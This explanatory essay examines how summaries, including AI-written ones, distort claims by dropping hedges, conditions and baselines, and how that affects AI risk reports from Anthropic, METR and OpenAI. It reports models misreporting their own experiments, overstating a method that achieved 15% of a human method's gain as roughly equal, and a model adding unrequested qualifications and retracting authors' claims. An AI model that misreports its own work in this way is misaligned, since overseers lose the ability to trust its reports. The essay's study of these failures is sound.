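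All the judges and rubric writers were Claude models, so other model families may behave differently. The study also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. One rubric passed only 5.6% of correct security reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. It would be 89% accurate on a set in which 90% of the reports were flawed, even though its balanced accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing.

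### Summaries with two readings

Some disagreements between judges and annotators have no right answer. Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous if it has two reasonable readings and is faithful on only one. In one example, Angela Merkel made a remark "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This can mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that the remark followed both Brexit and Trump's comments on climate change. The source supports only the second reading.

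Linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries and marked 131 (17%) as ambiguous after two experts had reviewed their decisions. They sorted the ambiguous sentences into 16 types, including vague wording, generalisation and inferences that relied on common sense. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement on which sentences were ambiguous was about 0.40 before the review and about 0.73 in the final dataset.

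The researchers also had copies of Llama 3 70B debate whether each summary was faithful. Two copies began by defending the summary and two by attacking it. On the meeting summaries, the debates raised balanced accuracy from 68.2% to 75.1%, but also increased false alarms. When both sides had plausible arguments, the sentence was often ambiguous. A model that read these arguments identified ambiguous sentences with 71.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 59.3% for one that had only the list of types.

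Koupaee and colleagues recommend setting ambiguous summaries aside before scoring faithfulness, and found that judges agreed with annotators more often once these were removed. That makes sense for the Merkel sentence, but it could also remove real drift from a benchmark. In another of their examples, an article on medical cannabis said experts had found good evidence that it helps with chronic pain and some other conditions, but little or none for depression, headaches and epilepsy. The summary said that people rely on the drug for medical reasons, "but there is limited or no convincing evidence that it works". The researchers classify this as ambiguous because the words are correct in a different context. But the summary would misinform a patient with chronic pain, because it applies a finding about some conditions to all of them.

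### Designing a test for proposition drift

A better test could use pairs of sources that differ in only one part of a claim. Earlier studies come close. Paschali and colleagues changed single terms in radiology reports to see if the summaries changed to match, and Zahraei and colleagues wrote pairs of documents with opposite claims. To test for proposition drift, both sources in a pair should contain the same number or hedge, unless the pair varies the claim's strength.

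A model summarises two sources separately, without knowing what the test is about. A *reader* (a person or another model) then sees only one of the summaries and answers a question whose correct answer differs between the two sources.

| Part that differs | Source A | Source B | Question | Answers (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 14% chance that the company will confirm a leak | 14% chance that there is a leak | Could the authors be almost sure that there is a leak? | Yes, no |
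| Condition | 70% chance of a flood if emissions stay high | 70% chance of a flood whether or not emissions stay high | Does the 70% apply if emissions fall? | No, yes |
| Baseline | Strokes halved, from 2% to 1% | Strokes halved, from 40% to 20% | How many fewer strokes were there per 1,000 patients? | 10, 200 |
| Group | 60% of patients under 65 improved | 60% of patients of all ages improved | Does the 60% include patients over 65? | No, yes |
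| Strength | The drug may reduce pain | The drug reduces pain | Do the authors leave open that the drug has no effect? | Yes, no |

A pair counts as correct only if the reader gives the right answer for both summaries. A reader that always says "yes" would get half of the yes/no questions right if they were scored separately, but it gets no pairs right. Random guessing on those questions gets a quarter of the pairs right. The baseline pair also catches a problem that entailment misses. "The drug halved the risk of a stroke" is a faithful summary of both sources, but the reader can't tell from it whether the drug prevented 10 strokes or 200.

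The reader also needs the option of answering "the summary doesn't say", so that testers can separate omission from drift. The instructions should tell the reader to take a forecast without a condition at face value, as an ordinary reader would. Suppose a model summarises 100 sources with conditional forecasts. Twenty summaries leave out the forecast, 50 keep it with its condition, and 30 keep it without. The model kept the condition in 50% of cases, which is the kind of figure that KEEP-Bench reports. The drift rate is more specific:

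drift rate = forecasts that lost their condition / forecasts kept = 30 / 80 = 37.5%

Before using the test, researchers should give the reader the full sources and discard any pair the reader gets wrong, since those errors can't come from the summaries. The sources should also use invented names and places, as KEEP-Bench does. If the reader is a model, people should also answer a sample of the questions, because a model might guess a missing condition that a person would not.

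## Ways to keep the claim intact

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to be careful, but the evidence that this works looks contradictory. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion in the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee collected. Asking models to preserve the level of certainty reduced distortion in tests by Belem and colleagues and by Du and colleagues, but much of it remained.

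### Why the prompting results differ

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key instruction | "do not introduce any inaccuracies" | "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text" | not to turn hedged statements into definite ones |
| Task | summarise abstracts | rewrite single scientific findings | summarise or simplify hospital documents |
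| Models | 2023 to early 2025 | late 2024 to 2026 | 2025 |
| Measure | broad, present-tense or advisory conclusions | change in overall certainty | certainty attached to each diagnosis |

The difference in measures alone could explain the conflict. Llama 3.3 wrote that a study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin", and Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as an overgeneralisation despite the hedge. A model could therefore keep every "may" and "suggests" and still do badly on their test.

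The wording of the instruction probably matters too. In Belem and colleagues' tests, telling models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate lowered the share of paraphrases that became more certain by only about 2 percentage points. Adding the sentence about certainty lowered it by another 5 points.

Model age is a weaker explanation, because Llama 3.3 was tested in both studies and the accuracy prompt had opposite effects on two models of similar age. With that prompt, DeepSeek broadened the claims in more abstracts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in fewer.

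The clinical result is hard to attribute to one sentence in the prompt, because Du and colleagues also told the models to use only information from the source and to preserve its level of detail. Those instructions may have produced fuller summaries with more room for hedges.

It therefore helps to ask explicitly for hedges to be preserved, though the improvement is likely to be only partial. None of the three studies tested whether this request also preserves the group or time period a claim applies to, so it makes sense to mention those as well. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind, with separate rules for hedges and numbers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest having developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense, but they didn't test this.

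### When a request for accuracy weakens the claim

Some newer models add unsupported qualifications when asked to be accurate. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. They counted qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph, such as a warning that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion.

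When the prompt asked for text that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra's paragraphs about results contained 1.30 of these qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6-astra retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro added almost no qualifications.

None of the models added unsupported qualifications when asked only for polishing. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without any mention of review, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it did for peer review.

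Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. An author might welcome the corrections, but in a summary even a justified correction hides what the source claimed. The instruction "be accurate" can mean accurate about the source or about the world, and "preserve the source's certainty" avoids that ambiguity. The study tested revision, so the same models may add fewer doubts when they summarise.

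### Recording each claim before summarising

An editor can also write down the parts of a claim before anyone shortens it, then check the summary against that record. Consider this invented sentence:

> According to the trial report, taking the drug every day probably cuts the share of adults under 65 who have a migraine in a given month from 40% to 30%.

A model then summarises it as "The drug cuts migraines by 25%."

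| Part | Record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Event | having at least one migraine | number of migraines |
| Condition | taking the drug every day | missing |
| Group | adults under 65 | missing |
| Time window | a month | missing |
| Baseline | 40% without the drug | missing |
| Source | the trial's authors | missing |
| Strength | probably | stated as fact |

The 25% is a correct relative reduction, since 10 is a quarter of 40, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal a problem. The record shows that the figure now describes a different event, without any of its original qualifications.

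The checker should fill in the right-hand column before seeing the record, because someone who already knows that patients took the drug daily may read that condition into the summary. The record should also include the exact source passage, so an editor can tell whether a mismatch comes from the summary or from a mistake in the record.

A corrected summary might read, "Taken daily, the drug probably lowers the share of adults under 65 who get a migraine in a given month from 40% to 30%, the trial's authors say." If there is room for only six words, "The drug may help prevent migraines" leaves out the size of the effect but doesn't misstate it.

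#### Systems that already keep records

Several research tools keep parts of such a record. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes a database of 308,802 claims from 31,741 papers. The database links each claim to the AI system and the group of people it concerns, which matters because one paper often covers several groups. *Natural Language Processing in Support of Evidence-based Medicine* (2025) describes TrialsSummarizer, a program that links each word of a summary to an aspect of the trials, such as the population, treatment or outcome.

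A badly designed record can itself cause drift. *SciClaims* (2025), a system for analysing biomedical claims, instructs a model to "emphasize generalization". One of its example answers is "Exposure to blue light before sleep can reduce melatonin production", which leaves out who took part in the study. A summary that matched this record exactly could still be too broad.

*PaperTrail* (2026) extracts claims from papers, one paragraph at a time, so that readers can check AI answers. Each claim is meant to be indivisible. If a forecast's condition is in the next paragraph, the extracted claim may omit it.

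The order of the steps also matters. The system in *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) summarises a paper before extracting claims from the summary, so any change the summary makes to a claim's meaning could carry over into the extracted data. The researchers also ran a version that extracted claims only from word-for-word quotations, which lets them check for such changes.

These tools show that records can be built on a large scale, but not that summaries written from them keep more qualifiers. Liao and colleagues came closer to testing this when they had models write paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results. GPT-6-astra's paragraphs about results contained 0.52 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, down from 1.30 when it revised the paper's original text. But the prompt for this task didn't mention peer review, which could account for the drop. The measure also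 counts only added doubts, so it can't show whether the models left out real conditions.

### Comparing rewrites with the source

Another option is to have a model produce several rewrites and a judge reject any that change the source's level of certainty. Belem and colleagues suggest this, and Du and colleagues suggest checking outputs afterwards, but neither team tested its suggestion.

An imperfect judge can still reduce distortion. Suppose 40 of 100 rewrites are distorted, and the judge catches 80% of those but also rejects 15% of the 60 good ones. It passes 8 distorted rewrites and 51 good ones, so the distorted share falls from 40% to about 14%. The gain would be smaller if the judge missed the subtlest changes, as the LLM judges in the test with 80 planted edits often did. If a model makes the same mistake in every rewrite, there may be no good version to choose.

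The judge should compare the rewrite with its source, not only look for weaknesses. Liao and colleagues had models review a paragraph as a peer reviewer would and then revise it. After one round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25.3% of the original claims, compared with 0.2% when it only polished the text. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2% after its own review. The prompt told the models to address the review, so some retractions were to be expected, but a summariser that retracted claims in this way would replace the source's judgement with its own.

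Worked examples are a simpler aid, with better evidence that they help. In the KEEP-Bench tests, Gemma 4 31B kept far more conditions when its instructions included such examples.

### Training for preserved certainty

Both teams also propose training models on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalising rewrites that don't. In the closest test of this, researchers retrained Tulu 3 to prefer faithful summaries, which roughly halved its bias against claims that conflict with accepted knowledge. They didn't measure ordinary hedges.

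Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge their own answers. They asked a model each question ten times, measured how often its answers agreed, and added a matching hedge to each answer. They then trained the model on the results. It learned to write, for example, "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of Anything Else." They scored answers by how closely the wording matched the model's confidence:

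score = 1 − average gap between how certain each claim sounds and how confident the model is

In the version of this score for whole sets of questions, 0.5 means that the model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, and 1 means that they match perfectly. Training raised the score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78, but its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the set of questions.

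This skill could hurt a summariser, which needs to express the source's confidence rather than its own. A developer could adapt the method by replacing the model's confidence in the formula with the source's. If "possible" counts as 0.5 and a flat statement as 1, a summary that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" would score 0.5 for that claim. The number assigned to each hedge would also have to match how the document uses it, since Eikema and colleagues treat "likely" as 55–70%, while the IPCC uses it to mean at least 66%.

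*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that tags each sentence with its confidence level. A model then edits the text for style and must keep every level the same. A summariser could use similar tags to mark the source's certainty.

A reward that penalises only overstatement would encourage a model to hedge everything. The developers of *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guarded against this by reducing the reward for too many hedges:

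final reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

The number of hedges a caption can include without penalty depends on its length, and five excess hedges cut the reward to about 61% of its value. This rule would work less well for summaries, because a short summary of a very uncertain report may need a hedge in every sentence. A reward that compared each claim with the source would penalise both missing and unnecessary hedges.

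### Standard wordings from medicine

GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, gives reviewers standard phrases for each combination of effect size and certainty, so that they don't choose hedges by feel. Elfeky and colleagues used these phrases, called *informative statements*, in their review of oxygen therapy.

The reviewers first used their thresholds to class each absolute effect as trivial, small, moderate or large. They then rated how certain the evidence was, lowering the rating for problems such as biased trials or a confidence interval that crossed a threshold. For lung collapse, the interval ran from 28 to 109 extra cases per 1,000, crossing the threshold of 50 for a large effect. Their rule lowers the rating by one level in that case.

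| Comparison and outcome | Change per 1,000 | Certainty | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| More oxygen: infection | 16 fewer | very low | "may reduce" it "slightly", but the evidence is "very uncertain" |
| More oxygen: death | 3 more | low | "may result in little to no difference" |
| More oxygen: collapse of part of a lung | 65 more | low | "the evidence suggests" a "large increase" |
| Breathing support after surgery: death | 1 fewer | high | "does not reduce" it |

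Because the wording follows the absolute effect, a 17% relative increase in deaths becomes "little to no difference". The fixed phrases also make some errors easier to catch. A plain statement signals high certainty, so if an editor cuts "may" from a low-certainty finding, a program can flag the change without interpreting the sentence.

The phrases cover the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence, but the writer still has to state the group and the time window. "Does not reduce mortality" is in the present tense, so Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as a generalised conclusion. Elfeky and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find the wording ambiguous. Few patients would guess that "may" and "the evidence suggests" both mark low certainty, so a summary for the public should state the certainty rating too.

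It is unclear how well language models follow such templates. The study that gave ChatGPT a prompt based on Cochrane's guidance didn't score absolute risks separately.

### What careful wording costs

Keeping every part of a claim takes space. The corrected migraine summary has 28 words, only three fewer than the source. With a strict word limit, a summariser who keeps claims intact will have to report fewer of them.

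Extra qualifications can also make a text harder to read. In a small study by Liao and colleagues, people found the rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain. AI reviewers rated the same rewrites clearer and gave them higher scores. Those scores fell when the researchers removed only the qualifications. A developer who used such a reviewer to reward a summariser could train it to add hedges that readers don't want.

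Too many hedges also make each one less informative. Suppose a report makes 20 claims and hedges five of them. If a summary puts "may" in all 20, only a quarter of its hedges mark claims that the report hedged, and readers would have good reason to ignore them. These studies didn't measure whether readers ignore such hedges.

Readers respond to confident wording. Belem and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues and by Guingrich and colleagues in which more confident AI text changed people's beliefs more. They also cite two studies that link such text to overreliance. In the survey on generics by Peters and colleagues, participants rated hedged conclusions as less credible than generics and said they would be less likely to read more about the hedged conclusions, share them or use them. A hedge is supposed to lower credibility when the evidence is weak, though a writer who wants attention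 may see this as a drawback.

A writer can save space by stating a shared condition once, as in "All the forecasts below assume that emissions stay high." This is easier to read than ten sentences that each begin with "if", and it works for someone who reads the whole summary. But anyone who copies a single forecast, including a model writing the next summary, can easily omit the condition. The forecasts people are most likely to quote should therefore each state the condition.

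## Risk reports that AI helps to write

A risk report explains what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, for people who must decide how to respond. AI developers publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model, and some also publish periodic reports on the risks from their models as a group. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on AI risks for governments. Intelligence assessments cover threats to national security in a similar way, and American ones use the probability words in ICD 203.

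Most readers never see the evidence behind a risk report. Its authors condense test results into the report, and journalists and chatbots then condense it further.

### From test logs to headlines

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a 186-page report on the risks from its AI. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for the detail but noted that it meant another document this long to read every so often. Most people will rely on a shorter version instead.

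| Layer | What it contains | What can drop out at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs | each score, answer or survey response | missing data and odd cases |
| Findings | what the authors conclude from the tests | which models, tasks and settings they tested |
| Risk rating | a word such as "low" | the exact harm, and doubts about the rating |
| Executive summary | the ratings and the main reasons | conditions and dates |
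| News | one or two claims | the source, and whether it observed or predicted the event |

Anthropic's previous report, from February, contained an error in the first step. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, and its summary counted one missing response as a negative. This matters in a small survey. If nine of ten people say no and the tenth doesn't reply, "all ten said no" is false, and the missing response might have been the only yes.

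METR had several other objections to the survey and concluded that the report's evidence did not support its claim of a very low risk. But METR agreed with the claim because of later evidence. The sentence "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is therefore accurate about the risk but omits METR's verdict on the report. By contrast, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in a separate report on the same model "generally clearly represented".

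Part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers *misalignment*, which means that an AI system has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. One of that part's eight main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". A summary that shortened this to "misalignment is very unlikely" would drop three restrictions. Anthropic makes separate claims about misalignment it already knows of and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It claims that the expected harm from these is low, not that either is improbable.

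"Very unlikely" is also stronger than any of the four sub-claims that support it, which Anthropic words as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This can be justified because several pieces of weak evidence can add up. Suppose each of four lines of evidence would lower an even chance to 25% on its own, or odds of 1 to 3. If the four are independent, together they lower the odds to 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. If they all rest on the same test, the chance stays at 25%. A reader who sees only "very unlikely" can't tell how much the conclusion depends on the evidence being independent.

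The ratings can also hide changes over time. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". A news story that reports only "low" sounds reassuring because it leaves out the increase.

### Where AI has a documented role

AI took part in reviewing the August report, whose misalignment part has a section of about two pages titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". This doesn't establish whether Claude also drafted or condensed any of the report. Anthropic has said that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, but that isn't evidence about who writes its risk reports. It is also unclear how much AI contributes to the International AI Safety Report or to finished intelligence assessments.

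AI's role is easier to see in some news coverage. Techkoll's *OpenAI publicerar egna mätningar av hur kodningsagenter påverkar AI-forskningen* (2026), a Swedish item about two OpenAI publications, has a label that says AI wrote it and names the person who reviews it. This AI-written summary makes clear that the measurements are OpenAI's own. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's safety threshold, also lists "Beacon Bot" in its byline but doesn't specify what the bot did. It is among the more careful accounts of the threshold. Two good examples can't show how often AI-written coverage gets such claims right.

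### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company amended it twice in the next two weeks.

The amendments concern the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for AI that speeds up AI development. Zinner explains that the policy defines a doubling as making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would make in two at the baseline pace. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further. Anthropic meets the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" such a doubling.

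On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had done so. It based this judgement on its general rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what its current models had done.

Because of the word "or", an observed doubling is only one way to meet the threshold. The table compares the filing and the policy behind it with an invented but likely misreading, "AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research."

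| Part | Filing and policy | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Anthropic determines that it has met a threshold | a doubling has happened |
| Quantity | pace at which AI capabilities improve | speed of research |
| Basis | expected future models and the overall rate of progress | implied observation |
| Comparison | pace without significant help from AI | missing |
| Cause | AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part | AI accounts for all of it |
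| Source | Anthropic | missing |

The policy warns that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. If researchers run twice as many experiments but learn little from the extra ones, their productivity, measured by the number of experiments, doubles while progress barely changes.

A chatbot that found only the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 could make the opposite mistake and report that Anthropic has not met the threshold. The card, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this is compatible with the filing, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

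A summary that dismissed the determination as "only a forecast" would be misleading. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that produced it is finished, so waiting for them would mean acting late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and forecasts for future models are among the material that Anthropic had METR leave out of a public report.

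#### How others described the threshold

Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, covered the 2 November version. The page's description kept the "may" and the distinction between current and future models, but called the threshold Anthropic's "RSI threshold". RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build still better ones. A doubled pace might be a sign of that process, but it is a narrower event that a company could reach without the process sustaining itself.

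Four days before Anthropic announced its determination, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation, and wrote that the opinions were personal, not METR's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted the conclusion under the label "Ajeya Cotra (METR)", directly below a quotation from METR itself. The affiliation is correct, but a skimming reader could easily mistake the conclusion for METR's.

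Forecasts about other companies' thresholds have the same problem as the aliens market. FutureSearch gave a roughly 30% chance of a "reported threshold crossing" at Google DeepMind by late 2027. The company could cross a threshold without reporting it, or report it after the deadline.

### What was "twice as fast"

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the assessment's main conclusion in full. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that can be graded, which excludes much of what researchers do, such as deciding what to study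 next.

| Account | What is twice as fast | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| METR | improvement on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Associated Press, opening sentence | development of Anthropic's AI systems | a year ago |
| Line for sharing the story on social media | development of Anthropic's AI systems | last year |
| Mowshowitz | advance of capabilities | March 2024 to October 2025 |

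The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) mentioned "well specified tasks" further down. The version for sharing on WGAU's page of the same title (2026) also dropped "around" from "around twice as quickly", so people who saw the story only as a link got the broadest and most certain version.

Mowshowitz kept the dates but changed what the range of uncertainty meant. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz labelled these two numbers "CI", for confidence interval. METR's confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, was for a narrower estimate, that a combined benchmark score was rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The interval allowed only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave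 estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Brinsa reports two more figures that are easy to misapply. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This figure reflects the staff's impression of their own speed, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR also estimated that by October 2026, AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, not 80% of the progress. If the pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8, which is 40% of the new pace.

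### Forty-six per cent of which tasks?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October, the company's AI agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that researchers had handed to them and that would take a person two to four hours. News outlets shortened this in several ways.

| Where | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The Rundown AI, description | "46% of delegated research tasks taking humans two to four hours" | little |
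| The Rundown AI, headline | "nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours" | delegation dropped |
| The Rundown AI, image text | "half its long research tasks" | delegation and hours dropped, 46% rounded up |
| Udinmwen, text for social media | "46% of multi-hour research jobs" | delegation dropped, hours made vague |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) has all three wordings on one page, so a chatbot's answer could depend on which one it uses.

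Agents' success rate on delegated tasks can differ from their success rate on all tasks because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose researchers have 1,000 tasks of two to four hours and give 400 to agents, which complete 184. The agents have completed 46% of the tasks they were given and 18% of all the tasks. If the agents could have completed only 20% of the other 600, because researchers kept the work that agents are bad at, their success rate on the full set would be about 30%. It could instead be higher than 46% if researchers mostly delegate hard tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

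The choice of which tasks to delegate also complicates the trend. The success rate doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46%. Even if agents had completed 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones throughout, the rate would have risen this much if easy tasks had grown from 7.5% to 65% of those delegated. Nothing suggests so large a shift, and the agents have probably improved. But "agents doubled their success rate on the tasks they were given" is a safer summary than "agents became twice as good at research".

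The 46% doesn't apply to longer projects either. The chances multiply, as in Carlsmith's chain of steps, so an agent with an independent 46% chance of completing each of a project's five tasks unaided will finish the whole project unaided about 2% of the time.

The average also covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The description of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) restates the 25% by saying that agents "fail 75%" of such coding tasks. This is slightly too harsh, because a task that an agent can't finish alone may still go faster with its help.

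An earlier OpenAI figure could lead to a similar mistake. The company's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) warns in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* against concluding that research is three times faster, because the figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover.

### When models report on their own experiments

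AI could also affect a risk report at an earlier stage, if models run the tests and write up the findings. Suppose a company asks a model to invent a method for training AI, then compares its method with a human one that the model has not seen. The model's method achieves 15% of the human method's gain, but the model's write-up describes the two as roughly equal.

Someone who summarised only the write-ups could have reproduced them perfectly and still exaggerated the results. Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it had the results themselves and a human method to compare them with. The test covered only one task and two models, so it doesn't give a general rate of overstatement. Its findings fit earlier evidence that AI agents often attach real numbers to the wrong experiment when they write papers about their own work.

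Readers also need to know what the 15% is a percentage of. If the human method cut training costs by 20%, then 15% of that gain would be a 3% cut. A summary that reported "a 15% improvement" would make the model's method sound five times as good as it was.

A company that uses a model to assess that same model faces a circular problem. If the report assesses whether the model might deceive its developers, the company can't take the model's account of the evidence on trust. Using a different model would help, though two models with similar training could miss the same problems. The company still has to keep the underlying records available to people who can check them.

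### How an outside reviewer caught an understatement

In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, the private report's central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

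METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two". A strict faithfulness check would pass Anthropic's wording because 1.97 is less than 2, but 1.2 is also less than 2, and a reader of the public version couldn't tell which was closer to the actual figure.

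The difference matters most near a threshold. Suppose the estimate is 1.97 and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then there is about a 44% chance that the true factor is at least 2. The chance would be lower if, as Anthropic believed, the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. With an estimate of 1.2 and the same error, the chance would be practically zero.

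METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. It would therefore be wrong to write that METR found that Anthropic understated the risk of catastrophe, because the understatement was about acceleration.

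METR criticized what Anthropic published, not how it was drafted, so this is not a documented case of AI causing an understatement, but it does show how an understatement spreads. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The article described the public report fairly, and its readers had no way to learn that the estimated speedup was nearly twofold.

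### What authors and reviewers can do

Authors can protect a claim by putting its basis in the sentence that people are most likely to quote. "We expect AI to double our pace of progress, but have not yet observed a doubling" is harder to misreport than "we have met the threshold" followed by an explanation. When an estimate is close to a threshold, authors should give the estimate and its range. A claim record for each rating would let a reviewer trace a rating of "low" to the exact harm, models, dates and test results.

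What a reviewer can catch depends on what the reviewer sees. METR's recent work with Anthropic shows how much the terms vary.

| Work by METR | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of testing | could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
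| Review of the misalignment section, October | the internal risk report only | could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | extensive internal data and interviews | redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

On the first of these, METR (2026) explains that the summary went into the model's system card. The terms of the second come from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). A reviewer who has only the report can find a mismatch between its summary and its body, but needs access to the survey responses to find that the authors counted a missing one as a "no".

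Checking a random sample of claims is not enough for a long report. Suppose a report has 500 claims and AI drafting has changed the meaning of ten. A reviewer who checks 50 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one changed claim, but will find only one on average. It makes more sense to check every claim that supports a rating or appears in the executive summary before sampling the rest.

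Reviewers also need to check for both overstated and understated risks, because losing a hedge can cause either. Dropping "may" from "the safeguard may fail" overstates the danger, while dropping it from "the safeguard may work" understates it. Some models also add doubts that the source doesn't express, or soften claims that conflict with what they treat as true. If a model treats a dangerous finding as implausible, it might therefore weaken a sentence that should worry a regulator, though nobody seems to have tested this on risk reports.

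Overstating a risk can lead to needless restrictions and make readers distrust later warnings, while understating it can delay a response until the harm is hard to reverse. A regulator who worries more about understatement should lower the level of risk that justifies action, not change the estimate. If a report gives a 4% chance of serious harm, the regulator can set the threshold for action at 2%. If a cautious summariser instead raises the 4% to 10%, later readers can't tell how much of the number reflects evidence and how much reflects caution.

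### Rules on disclosing AI drafting

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed or edited it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A risk report that a company's staff review before publication would probably be exempt, so readers may learn little from this rule about how AI helped to write it.

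Regulators could ask for more specific disclosure than "Written with the help of AI," which covers everything from correcting commas to deciding which test results to mention. A useful disclosure would identify which part of the work AI did and what a person checked the result against. For example, a reviewer who reads "A model condensed the survey responses in this section, and two researchers compared its summary with every response" knows what could have gone wrong and which records to ask for.
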